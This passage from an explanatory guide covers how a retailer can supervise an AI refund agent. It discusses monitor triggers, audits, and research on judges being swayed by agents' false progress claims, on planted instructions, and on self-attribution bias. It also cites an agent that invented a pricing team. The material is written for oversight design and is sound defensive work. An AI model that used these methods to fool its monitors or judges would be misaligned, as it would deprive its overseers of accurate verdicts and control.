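The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it more than doubled the misses on the real cases and tripled them on the artificial ones. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for both stages could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The increase appears in both tests, so it is more certain than its size.

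In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. An AI agent supervising refunds could make this mistake if a manager approved one exception and the customer asked for another later in the conversation.

These percentages come from software development and don't predict a retailer's error rates, but they can illustrate the choice it faces. Suppose they applied to its million conversations:

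- With the fast check alone, the retailer would have 1,868 correct flags and about 84,800 false alarms. Having people read them all would cost about $156,000 a month.
- With both stages, it would have 1,660 correct flags and about 4,000 false alarms, which would cost about $10,000.

The second stage would save about $145,000 but miss 208 violations that would otherwise be caught, a saving of about $700 per missed violation. That is worth accepting for a wrong $40 refund, but probably not for a takeover of a customer's account, which can cost far more than $700. The retailer can treat the two differently by adding a hard rule that sends flags on account changes to a person and prevents the second stage from clearing them.

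The cleared flags are also a good place to look for mistakes. In this example, about one in 390 of them is a real violation, compared with one in 6,900 of the conversations that the fast check never flagged, so an auditor would find about 18 times as many violations per hour there. The retailer should therefore audit the cleared flags at a higher rate and record which stage cleared each one.

### When someone manipulates the trigger

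Suppose the retailer uses a model-judged trigger to choose conversations for full review and audits a random share *q* of the rest. Let *r* be the share of violations that the trigger selects, and *s* the share of violations that a reviewer catches in the conversations they read.

The reviewer can catch a violation in two ways. The trigger selects it and the reviewer recognises it, which happens with probability *r* · *s*. Or the trigger misses it, the audit happens to pick it, and the reviewer recognises it, which happens with probability (1 − *r*) · *q* · *s*. Adding the two gives

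detection = *r* · *s* + (1 − *r*) · *q* · *s*.

In this example, the reviewer catches 85% of the violations it reviews, and the audit rate is 2%. At first the trigger selects 90% of violations. Then customers discover which wording keeps the risk score low, and the trigger selects only 20%. The table shows what happens to the retailer's 2,000 monthly violations.

| | Trigger catches 90% | Trigger catches 20% |
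|---|---|---|
| Violations the trigger selects | 1,800 | 400 |
| Of these, found by the reviewer | 1,530 | 340 |
| Violations the trigger misses | 200 | 1,600 |
| Of these, found by random audit | about 3 | about 27 |
| Detection | 77% | 18% |

The audit shows whether the agent has improved or the trigger is missing violations. A manager couldn't tell from the total alone, because confirmed violations would fall in either case, here from about 1,533 a month to 367. If the agent had improved and the trigger still worked, the audit would find fewer than one violation a month instead of 27.

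The retailer could usually detect the trigger's failure within a week or two by setting an alert for any week in which the audit finds four or more violations. The audit finds that many in about one week in 100 while the trigger works, and in almost nine weeks out of ten after it fails. The retailer would get about one false alert every two years.

The audit also gives a rough estimate of how many violations the trigger misses. Each violation the audit finds represents 1/(*q* · *s*), or about 59, that the trigger missed, so the 27 it found suggest about 1,600 missed violations. Chance alone could put the estimate anywhere between about 1,000 and 2,200. If the retailer doesn't know *s*, it can assume the reviewer catches every violation and count each finding as 50, which gives a low estimate.

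But the audit does almost nothing to repair the failure. It adds 27 violations to the 340 that the reviewer finds through the trigger, while the trigger misses 1,600. To restore detection to 77% through audits alone, the retailer would have to review about 88% of the conversations that the trigger didn't select. Instead, it should read the 27 cases, work out what they have in common and change the trigger. If most of them are refunds for goods that the warehouse never received back, a hard trigger on that fact will be more difficult to manipulate than a new instruction to the model.

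### Reducing the damage from a failed trigger

A trigger can set the level of review, not just whether one happens. In *FinHarness* (2026), a system for supervising AI agents that do financial work, a risk score determines whether a cheaper or a more advanced model checks each tool call, so even low-scoring calls get checked.

With this arrangement, the detection formula becomes *r* · *s* + (1 − *r*) · *w*, where *w* is the catch rate of the cheaper check. If *w* is 40% and the trigger's catch rate falls from 90% to 20%, detection falls from about 81% to 49%. Without the cheaper check, it would fall from about 77% to 18%. The benefit will be smaller if the wording that gets past the trigger also gets past the cheaper check, which is less likely if that check relies mainly on company records.

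The same risk applies to the audit. The formula assumes that the reviewer is as good at judging conversations the trigger missed as those it selected. If a customer's story gets past the trigger and then fools an auditor who reads the same transcript, the audit will wrongly find no problem. Auditors should therefore have information that the trigger lacked, such as the courier's delivery photograph or the warehouse's return scan. They also shouldn't know whether a conversation was selected by the trigger or at random, since they may read less carefully if they expect to find nothing.

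The audit rate depends mainly on who reads the conversations. Two per cent of the retailer's conversations is 20,000 a month. Sonnet could review them for about $350 and Claude Fable 5.2 for about $1,400, but people would cost about $36,000. Cutting the human audit to 0.2% would reduce its cost to $3,600. At that rate, the audit would find about three violations a month after the trigger failed, compared with one every three months before. The increase would still be noticeable, but in about half of all months the audit would find fewer than three violations, so the retailer could easily take two months or more to notice.

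It might be better to spend the same money having Fable audit all 20,000 conversations and having people check every violation it reports, plus a random 2,000 of the conversations it passes. This would test the auditor as well as the trigger, and would cost about $5,000 a month plus the time people spend checking Fable's reports.

The retailer must also prevent the agent from influencing the random choice. Ordinary code should make that choice after the conversation ends, so that neither the customer nor the agent can know during the conversation whether anyone will read it.

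## Deciding what the supervisor may read and what it may permit

The review ends in a soft verdict that wording can change, whether the conversation was selected by a trigger or at random. The retailer can make the verdict harder to manipulate by controlling what the supervisor reads, what question it answers, which records it sees, which model it runs on and what its verdict can permit.

### Hiding the agent's explanations

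In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier model approves or blocks each of the agent's actions. According to Anthropic, the classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it that the user implicitly approved a deletion. It doesn't see tool results either, because a file or web page may contain instructions planted by an attacker. If the agent follows such instructions and tries to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier can block the action because the user never asked for it.

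Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. Giving it the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. When it was given only tool calls, it missed the fewest of these actions, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly requested. The test set had 52 real cases, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested the effect of agents' explanations on a larger scale. The researchers took 800 records of agents doing tasks on websites and rewrote only the agents' written reasoning, leaving the actions and screenshots unchanged. Models judged whether each agent had completed its task. More confident wording raised the share of failed tasks that judges passed by 5 to 10 percentage points. False claims of progress raised it by 20 to 30 points for two of the judges. In one example, an agent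 booking a trip selected 31 March instead of 30 March as the arrival date. The judge identified the mistake at first, but passed the task after the researchers rewrote the reasoning to say that the date was right.

The judges had the screenshots, so a supervisor may overlook evidence it has been given. Warning the judges not to trust the reasoning helped only partly. For GPT-4o, it cut the effect of false progress claims from 27 points to 18. Removing the reasoning prevents this kind of manipulation, but it also lowered the share of real successes the judges recognised by up to 13 points. A retailer that hides its agent's explanations should likewise expect the supervisor to reject some good refunds because it can't see the reasons for them.

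The agent's text is still useful for catching its own mistakes. The Andon Labs agent that invented a pricing team did so in its intermediate working, where a supervisor could have seen it. The retailer can run a separate check that reads this working and is allowed to add flags but not remove them.

### Treating customers' statements as claims

Auto mode can rely on the user's messages because a coding agent works for its user, who has the authority to approve most of what it does. A customer has no authority to approve a refund, and gains from one at the retailer's expense. A retailer that copied auto mode exactly would protect its supervisor from being persuaded by the agent, but not by the customer.

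Tool results also differ. A coding agent's tools often return text written by strangers, while the retailer's order database is usually the most reliable source in the conversation. The table compares auto mode and a refund supervisor with OpenAI's reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, which OpenAI describes in *Auto-review*.

| Text | Auto mode | OpenAI's reviewer | Refund supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
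| User's or customer's messages | Reads them as authority | Reads them as authority | Reads them as claims |
| Agent's explanations | Hidden | Reads updates to the user, but not private reasoning | Hidden |
| Tool calls | Reads them | Reads relevant ones | Reads them |
| Tool results | Hidden | Reads relevant ones | Gets company records directly |

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published catch rates for their reviewers, but they used different tests, so the figures don't show which arrangement is better.

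To treat the customer's statements as claims, the retailer can give the supervisor a short list of them, with message numbers, next to the relevant records. This removes much of the effect of a confident tone or a long, orderly account. A separate model call should write the list, because the customer-facing agent could reintroduce its own interpretation.

Pramod and colleagues tested a similar design, in which one model call quotes the relevant passages and another judges the quotes without seeing the conversation. It was among their best monitors. When the second call read a summary by the first instead, the monitor gave about a quarter of the harmless conversations the highest possible suspicion score, mostly because the summary had influenced the verdict. Quotes are therefore safer than summaries, although they keep some of the customer's persuasive wording. The retailer could use plain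 fields for simple facts, such as the stated fault, and quotes where two statements conflict.

Claims can also gain false authority when one agent passes them to another. In Claude Code, when an agent delegates work to a second agent, the second receives the instruction as if it came from the user. Any task would then look authorised, so auto mode checks it before the first agent hands it over. Seymour Cash had no such protection when Claudius passed on forged board papers. A supervisor should treat a document as a claim by whoever supplied it, even if the agent it supervises forwards it.

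A list of claims loses information that other rules need. The rule that flags distress, for example, depends on how the customer writes, so it needs a supervisor that reads the original messages.

### Judging actions instead of words

The question the supervisor answers can matter as much as the text it reads. Pramod and colleagues at Oxford show this most clearly in their October 2026 benchmark, which tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 simulated conversations. The tests covered harmful tasks split into innocent-looking steps and instructions planted in material the agent reads. Some monitors rated how harmful the conversation's content was, while others rated what the agent did.

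The researchers measured performance by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful transcript higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect monitor has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Monitor rates | Split tasks | Planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's action | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| The conversation's content | 0.96 | 0.52 |

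The content-based monitor did little better than guessing on planted instructions because it reacted to them even in the harmless transcripts, where the agent had ignored them. Both monitors in the table read the whole conversation, but they answered different questions, and one scored every message while the other scored only the agent's. The action-based monitor did better on planted instructions with all nine models that ran both.

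A content-based supervisor at the retailer could make the same mistake. If a customer invents a story to get a refund and the agent refuses, the conversation contains an attempted fraud but the agent has done nothing wrong. The refusal could even make the supervisor more suspicious. With most models, the content-based monitor gave the agent's refusals an average suspicion score of at least 8 out of 10, apparently because a refusal mentions the suspected harm. Most of the action-based monitors gave them about 1.

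All the monitors were poor at finding the point where a split task turned harmful. The researchers marked a window from the agent's first harmful step to the completion of the overall goal, and counted a monitor's first flag as timely only if it fell inside that window. With false alarms limited to 10%, the best monitor in the main results gave a timely flag in 50% of harmful tasks, but the researchers had chosen the threshold that gave the best result on the test data. When they fixed the threshold beforehand, the same monitor's rate fell to 38%.

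Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early. Of the 21 that the researchers examined, 18 concerned preparation, such as drafting a fraudulent email that the agent had not yet sent. Stopping the agent at that stage may be sensible when the goal is a crime, but early signs are much weaker in customer service. Someone who asks how the retailer handles missing parcels, and then whether couriers take photographs, may be planning a false claim or waiting for a parcel. Because the money moves only after a refund request, the retailer can let the conversation continue and judge the request when it comes.

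One model wrote nearly all of the benchmark's text, including the simulated tool results, so the exact scores are weak evidence of how a retailer's supervisor would perform. The explanation for the gap is more likely to apply to retailers, since customer conversations also contain suspicious words that lead to no harm.

Customer-facing agents can also act through words, as the Air Canada chatbot did when it misstated the refund policy. The retailer should count any reply that commits the company to something as an action. The supervisor has to read that reply to judge it, but should not treat it as a reason to approve anything else. Wrongly turning a customer away needs its own rule.

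### Looking up the records independently

A supervisor that learns the delivery date from the agent's summary can check whether the summary is consistent, but not whether the date is right. Code should instead fetch the order, payments and earlier claims from the signed-in customer's account and give them to the supervisor with the request.

The best evidence for this comes from code review. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI compared an AI reviewer that saw only the proposed change to a program with one that could also search the rest of the code and run it. The reviewer with more access caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Independent facts can improve both, whereas stricter instructions usually improve one at the expense of the other. For example, a warehouse scan can expose a false claim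 that the headphones came back or confirm a true one.

Anthropic has made a similar change to auto mode. The classifier still can't read the output of the agent's commands, but it now gets some facts about the agent's surroundings. For example, Anthropic's software checks whether a destination is public or private before the agent sends code there. The classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks by an outside firm fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic added this kind of context and clearer rules on sharing data. The new rules may account for some of the improvement.

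The retailer should use code to supply the supervisor with the same types of records for every refund request. This is safer than letting the supervisor decide when to look something up. OpenAI's reviewer can make its own read-only checks, but OpenAI notes that it rarely does. If the records add 1,000 tokens to each of the retailer's 50,000 monthly requests, reading them with Claude Sonnet 5.5 would cost about $100 a month.

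Privacy is a stronger reason than price to limit what the supervisor can read. A supervisor that could search every account might reveal one customer's details in a verdict about another, so it should receive only the records of the account in question. Records can also be wrong. If a courier scans a parcel as delivered and then loses it, the supervisor will reject the customer's true claim that it never arrived, and anyone who reviews the flag will see a record that seems to support the rejection.

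### Using a different model

In Project Vend, Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. A supervisor model from another company might avoid three problems: leniency towards its own actions, a preference for its own writing, and mistakes it shares with the agent. The evidence differs for each.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether ten models were lenient toward their own actions. The models rated an action either in the conversation where they appeared to have taken it or in a new conversation where it came from the user. They tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct in the original conversation. In one test, this made a model five times as likely to approve a code change that had followed a planted instruction. Giving the models more time to reason didn't consistently help. Telling a model in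 a new conversation that it had written the action didn't produce the bias. The retailer can avoid much of this problem by starting a new conversation for every review, even if it keeps the same model.

Results on models' preference for their own writing are mixed. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had models rank answers to medical questions, including their own. Every model ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and hiding who wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, looked for judges favouring models from their own family and found no strong pattern.

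Shared mistakes are the hardest problem to solve by changing supplier. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. After adjustment for accuracy, having the same developer raised that agreement by only about two percentage points. On another set, having the same developer added about seven points, and sharing a basic design added about eight. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

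*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors in judges from different vendors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that, in practice, nobody is alerted when two models agree, and their agreement doesn't show whether both are right or both wrong.

Suppose a supervisor wrongly accepts 10% of all false refund claims, and the retailer's agent wrongly accepts 1,000 false claims a month. If the two models made unrelated mistakes, the supervisor would let through 100 of those 1,000 claims. But the claims that get past the agent are probably more convincing than most. If the supervisor accepts 40% of them, it lets through 400. The retailer should therefore measure the supervisor's catch rate on false claims that the agent has already accepted.

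Using different monitors still has some value. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Koran and others in which three different monitors together gained 2.4 times as much as three copies of one monitor. A reviewer that runs on the same model as the agent it reviews can also be useful. OpenAI uses one model both to write code and to review it. Trębacz and colleagues report that 46% of the reviewer's comments on fully AI-written changes led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of its comments on changes written by people.

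A second supplier means another contract and another company handling customers' data, and its model may be weaker. The retailer should first make sure every review starts in a new conversation. It can then choose whichever model catches the most false claims that its agent accepted, even if that model comes from the agent's supplier.

### Letting soft rules restrict but not permit

None of these measures makes a soft verdict reliable. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that testers misled their reviewer into approving commands, and they don't expect this kind of system to offer firm guarantees. The retailer therefore needs to limit what a wrong verdict can do:

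```
pay the refund only if
    every hard rule passes
    and the supervisor raises no flag
```

Under this arrangement, a soft rule can stop a refund that the hard rules allow, but it can't permit one that they forbid. Even a customer who could control the supervisor's decision would get no more than the hard rules allow. If the supervisor could make exceptions to the 30-day limit, a customer could get around the limit by manipulating the supervisor.

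Claude Code applies the same principle to its permission rules, which ordinary code checks before the classifier evaluates an action. Anthropic notes that a "deny" rule takes priority over any "allow" rule, even a more specific one. The classifier can't override a "deny" rule either.

The classifier has its own list of "hard denies", such as sending private code or passwords to an outside destination, which it should block whatever the user says. It also has "soft denies", which the user can lift by asking for the exact action. In Anthropic's example, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite a project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does.

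A user can't lift a hard deny by asking, but the rule can still fail because a model has to decide whether it applies and may not recognise a forbidden action. Anthropic tells companies to use code-checked rules for anything that must never happen.

The retailer shouldn't let customers lift a soft rule the way Claude Code lets its users. It could let a manager do so, provided the approval is in a staff system and covers one order and one amount. With OpenAI's reviewer, a user's approval is similarly narrow and covers a single retry of a blocked action. The reviewer can still refuse if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of block.

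The rules also need protection. Auto mode ignores classifier settings stored in a project's folder, because code copied from elsewhere could include settings that approve its own actions. The retailer should likewise keep its refund policy where the agent can't edit it, which rules out the agent's notes.

### One disputed refund under all five choices

A customer bought headphones for 40 dollars, and the courier delivered them four months ago. In message 1, the customer writes that one side went silent after a fall down the stairs. The agent explains that the guarantee covers faults but not accidents. In message 5, the customer writes that there was no fall, that the headphones never worked properly, and that a manager has already approved the refund. The agent accepts this and requests a refund, citing the manager's approval.

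The supervisor receives the following:

```
Action to judge:  refund order 123, 40 dollars, under the guarantee

Customer claims:  "they went silent after I dropped them" (message 1)
                  "they never worked properly" (message 5)
                  "your manager already approved this" (message 5)

Company records:  delivered 4 months ago
                  40 dollars paid, nothing refunded
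                  no earlier complaint about this order
                  no manager's approval for this order
```

The hard rules allow the refund because the guarantee is still running and the amount is no more than the customer paid. The supervisor doesn't see the agent's reason, so it sees the approval only as the customer's claim, which nothing in the records supports. It decides whether the guarantee covers this refund, not whether the customer sounds honest. It runs on a different model from the agent's and starts a new conversation, so it has no earlier decision of its own to stay consistent with. It flags the conflict between messages 1 and 5, and the program holds the refund.

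If the customer had never mentioned the fall or the manager, the supervisor would have found no conflict and would probably have allowed the refund. The five choices can't catch a lie that nothing contradicts, but the hard rules limit the loss to 40 dollars.

Another customer bought the same headphones 13 months ago. They failed after 11 months, and the customer phoned the retailer straight away. An employee promised a refund but forgot to record the call. The customer has now written to ask where the money is.

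This customer is telling the truth, but code refuses the refund because the guarantee has ended, and the supervisor can't override it. The other four choices would also count against the customer. The promise is only a claim, and the supervisor can't see the agent's explanation of why it believed the story. A refund after the guarantee has ended looks like a breach of policy when judged as an action. The records don't mention the call, and a model from another company would find the same gap. The customer needs a person who can listen to the call recording or has the authority to pay without it.

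## Deciding what happens after a flag

The customer who was promised a refund that nobody recorded needs help from a person, but the retailer can't afford to have a person handle every flagged conversation. It can respond to a flag in five ways.

| Response | Example | When it suits | If the flag is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | The agent asks twice for an order number | The harm is small or already done | Little is lost |
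| Correct the reply | A draft gives customers 60 days to return goods instead of 30 | A company document settles the point | The correction may add a mistake |
| Hold the action | The customer has told two stories about the headphones | The harm is hard to undo and the supervisor is unsure | An honest customer gets the money later |
| Block | The agent tries to send a customer's parcel to a stranger | The harm is hard to undo and the supervisor is nearly certain | The agent refuses an honest customer |
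| Hand over to a person | The customer may be in danger, or disputes a refusal | The case needs authority or sympathy that the agent lacks | Staff lose a few minutes |

Holding suits most doubtful refunds, because an honest customer loses a day, while the retailer may never recover a wrongly paid refund. The conversation continues while the request waits, and the agent can say that a colleague will confirm the refund by tomorrow.

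The retailer can work out when to hold. Let *p* be the probability that a flag is right, *M* the loss if a real violation goes ahead, *W* the cost of refusing an honest customer, and *H* the cost of holding the action while a person checks it. If that person always decides correctly, the expected costs are

- allow: *p* · *M*
- block: (1 − *p*) · *W*
- hold: *H*.

Suppose a wrong refund costs 40 dollars, a wrongful refusal costs 20 dollars in future business, and a hold costs 3 dollars, mostly for five minutes of staff time. Holding is cheapest when *p* is between *H*/*M*, or 7.5%, and 1 − *H*/*W*, or 85%. The retailer should pay and record the flag below that range, and block the refund above it. For an account takeover that would cost 1,000 dollars, the lower limit drops to 0.3%, so even a slight suspicion justifies a hold.

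*M* should include only losses that the retailer can't reverse. The retailer should set *p* to the share of a rule's past flags that reviewers confirmed rather than to a model's stated confidence, which may be wrong and which a customer may be able to influence.

*W* is the hardest to estimate. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) deals with the same problem in card fraud at a large online merchant. It counts a wrongly declined purchase as a chance of losing the sale plus a chance of losing everything the customer would have bought later. A retailer that leaves out those later purchases will block too often.

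### Correcting an agent during a call

*How to build a background observer for voice AI guardrails* (Parmelee, 2026) describes a way to correct an agent without making the caller wait. Its example is a ride-share company's support line, built with LiveKit's software for voice agents. Each time the caller speaks, a second, more capable model checks up to ten of the caller's latest turns for immediate danger, threats, discrimination, harassment and fraudulent claims. If it finds one, the software adds an instruction to the agent's context for its next turn. For suspected fraud, the instruction is to keep collecting information as normal and not accuse the caller.

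The agent has usually replied once before the instruction arrives, so a refund it requested in that reply could already have gone through. The observer also doesn't check what the agent says, so it would have missed the Air Canada chatbot's mistake. It gives each type of instruction only once per call, so an agent that disregards one gets no reminder. According to the fraud instruction, the account is already under internal review, but the example code only writes a log entry, so a company would have to build the review itself.

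### Showing staff only the flagged conversations

Google's supervisor assist relies on people to intervene. According to Google Cloud's *User guide*, it scans every conversation and shows staff only those that meet an alert rule. It assigns calls in turn to available supervisors, who can watch the conversation and transfer the caller to a human agent.

The rules can use a sentiment score from −1 to 1, conditions written in plain language, or both. One example rule in Google Cloud's *User guide* to the version for human agents sends an alert when the score falls below −0.01, which would include customers who are barely annoyed. Sentiment is a poor sign of a wrong refund, because a customer who has just talked the agent into one is probably pleased. The retailer would therefore need a plain-language condition for doubtful refunds. Sentiment fits the product's stated aims better. Google Cloud's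 *Supervisor assist overview* says that supervisors can step in before a customer becomes frustrated and transfer promising conversations to sales staff. Google's software can also record scores without sending an alert, which is a record-only response.

Neither LiveKit's guide nor Google's describes holding a refund. A retailer that used either product would still need a program between the agent and the payment system.

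### What a person needs at the hand-over

A reviewer who receives a flagged case needs to know what the supervisor has paused and be able to release it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a flag without this connection is only a notification. Google's set-up includes an automatic summary of the conversation, which saves reading time. The retailer should also show the reviewer the supervisor's quotes and the company records, since a summary can mislead.

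A reviewer also needs more options than approving or rejecting an action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two kinds of human check in Amazon's software for building agents. A person can either approve the proposed action or take control and change the details or add information first. With the second kind, the retailer's reviewer could change a doubtful 40-dollar refund into a free replacement.

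### If the supervisor is slow or unavailable

A supervisor will sometimes fail to give a verdict, and companies handle this in opposite ways. If Microsoft's content filter for hosted models is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered. The response includes an error marker but has the usual success status code, so a developer who doesn't check for the marker won't notice that the filter didn't run. In LiveKit's example, the software logs the error and the call continues. Claude Code's auto mode, according to Anthropic, denies any action for which the server returns no verdict.

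When the supervisor fails, the retailer should let ordinary replies go out unchecked but hold refunds, credits and account changes. Stopping the whole chat service would let down every customer. The hard rules still work during the outage because they don't need a model.

With 50,000 refund requests a month, the retailer receives about 70 in an average hour, so a two-hour supervisor outage would leave about 140 on hold. The supervisor can judge them when it returns, without help from staff. If 3% of them are violations, as in the earlier example, paying all 140 without review would lose only about 170 dollars, at 40 dollars per violation. But a customer who discovers that the retailer pays whenever the supervisor is slow has a reason to slow it down, so holding requests is the safer default.

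The retailer should also record a timeout separately from a refusal. Otherwise an outage could leave honest customers with a record of suspected fraud. OpenAI separates the two in Codex, and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action is unsafe.

### Stopping after repeated blocks

A block doesn't have to end the conversation. When OpenAI's reviewer denies an action, Codex tells the agent to find a safer alternative or ask the user, and not to seek the same result by another route. In an illustration by Trębacz and colleagues, based on 10,000 actions from internal use, the reviewer checked 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and asked the user after the other three. The retailer's agent could similarly respond to a blocked refund by offering a repair under the guarantee.

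A person should step in when an agent is blocked repeatedly. Claude Code's auto mode pauses after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Users can't change these limits. OpenAI's reviewer interrupts the agent after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

A limit on refusals helps against customers who keep trying. In the earlier example, a customer who tried 50 times had a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. If a person takes over after three refusals, the chance of getting past the agent falls to about 6%. The retailer has to count refusals across conversations, or the customer can reset the count by starting a new one.

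The supervisor also has to choose the right person to ask for approval. Claude Code asks its user, but a retailer can't ask customers to approve their own refunds, so the request must go to staff. A request made at night can wait until morning.

Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. If many of the retailer's customers reach the limit in the same week, the retailer should suspect a faulty rule or missing records before suspecting the customers.

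### How many people the flags need

Suppose the retailer's supervisor catches 85% of the 2,000 monthly violations and people check every flag. The table uses the same five minutes per review and hourly wage as the earlier estimates.

| False-alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Share that are right | Hours a month | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,700 | 9,980 | 15% | 970 | $21,000 |
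| 0.1% | 1,700 | 998 | 63% | 220 | $4,800 |

Reducing false alarms saves about 750 hours a month. Raising the catch rate from 85% to 95% would find another 200 violations and add only 17 hours of review. But a supervisor tuned to catch more violations usually raises more false alarms.

The five minutes are an assumption, and good figures are scarce. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in instant payments, assumes a median of six minutes per case and notes that no public source exists for that figure. A few long cases raise its average to about 7.2 minutes. At that average, the queue with a 1% false-alarm rate would take 1,400 hours.

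Reviewers can't be busy all the time, because flags arrive unevenly. If they spend 80% of a 160-hour month on reviews, the retailer needs eight reviewers if each flag takes five minutes, or 11 if each takes 7.2 minutes. With a 0.1% false-alarm rate, it needs two or three.

Some companies leave most flags to machines. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), monitors of AI agents at Anthropic flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them. At that rate, the retailer's staff would read about six of their 11,680 flags. Reading so few can be enough to spot common faults, but it isn't enough when each flag delays a customer's refund.

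### When people approve every action

The calculations above assume people recognise a violation when they see one. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid participants who worked with Claude Code and approved or refused its actions. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with one for a clearly dangerous command. The participants knew they were in a study but not what it measured.

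People stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode's classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. In 800 cases the classifier blocked a command that the person had approved, and in six cases the person blocked a command that the classifier had allowed. People stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

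Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results when it made auto mode the default. The testers worked in a practice environment, where destroying a file wouldn't have mattered to them, and developers may be more careful with their own projects. Even so, Claude Code's ordinary users approve 97% of such requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't show how many dangerous ones people miss.

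The study is strong evidence against asking a person to approve every action while doing something else. It is much weaker evidence about how a retailer's reviewers would perform. The testers saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones and wanted to get on with a coding task, whereas a reviewer's whole job is to judge refunds, and about one in seven flagged cases is a real violation even with the higher false-alarm rate.

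### Trained reviewers who see only flagged cases

Amarasinghe and colleagues studied the queue that most closely matches the retailer's. In their study, a merchant's software approved purchases with low risk scores, rejected those with very high scores and sent most of the rest to professional fraud analysts. About 15% of the purchases in that middle band were fraudulent, almost exactly the same share as in the retailer's queue. The analysts could approve a case, reject it or pass it to a senior colleague.

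The researchers found no evidence that analysts decided better when they saw an explanation of the software's risk score. The experiment compared ways of presenting a case, so it can't show whether analysts catch more when they see only flagged purchases.

A more direct test comes from medicine. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal work over nine months. About 1% of the scans the radiologists read in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of the 14 radiologists later read the same 100 scans, half of which showed cancer, in one session and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

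The second session took place in a laboratory, so the share of cancers wasn't the only difference. The radiologists raised more false alarms there, 27% compared with 20%, though that gap could be due to chance. The result still suggests that experts miss a larger share of violations when violations are rare, and that filtering out harmless cases helps them catch more. Reducing the retailer's false alarms could therefore improve its reviews as well as shorten them.

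The difference could be large. If the retailer's reviewers missed 30% of the violations the supervisor flagged, the two together would catch 60% of all violations. If they missed 12%, the figure would be 75%. These percentages come from searching images for tumours, so they only illustrate the size of the effect.

More general evidence supports this. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a 2025 study in which sending people selected cases caught about 15% more problems than having them oversee everything, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of hospital alerts, 30 of which found mainly negative effects. Frequent false alarms led some staff to ignore alarms, including ones that might have signalled a patient getting worse.

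Tiredness is an uncertain explanation for reviewers' errors. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who judges the first 50 cases perfectly and then gets steadily worse. When the reviewer saw every action, 39% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 22% when the reviewer saw only the riskiest 72%. This result follows from the assumption that people tire in this way. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 clinicians and found no link between how many patients they saw and how often they accepted computer alerts.

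The number of alerts at each visit did matter. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received per visit. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats about the same patient. Accepting a reminder isn't always the right decision, so acceptance rates don't directly measure mistakes. These findings are still a good reason to combine all the flags from one conversation into a single case, and not to raise the same doubt again after a reviewer has settled it.

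Reviewers also need the right evidence. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents' work. They ran tests and inspected results but never ran the check that would have revealed a hidden fault. They felt about equally confident whether a task's faults were easy or hard for them to find. A refund reviewer can make the same mistake by carefully rereading a persuasive conversation without checking the company records.

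### Customers who are wrongly stopped

If every flag led to a block, a retailer with a 1% false-alarm rate could wrongly refuse nearly 120,000 requests a year. For their code reviewer, OpenAI's researchers prioritized reducing false alarms over catching every fault, because people stop using a check that gets in their way. Customers can't switch off a retailer's supervisor, but they can respond to wrongful refusals by shopping elsewhere.

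False alarms may be more common in some languages than in others. In *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, a developer complains that Microsoft's filter blocked harmless French messages much more often than English ones, even though French is one of the languages Microsoft used to train and test it. One developer's experience is weak evidence, but a retailer can easily compare false-alarm rates across its customers' languages.

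If the agent names the fact behind a refusal, such as the delivery date, an honest customer can dispute it. The retailer can still keep its risk scores and review limits secret. When a soft rule holds a refund, the agent can say that a colleague is checking it and ask for useful evidence, such as a photograph.

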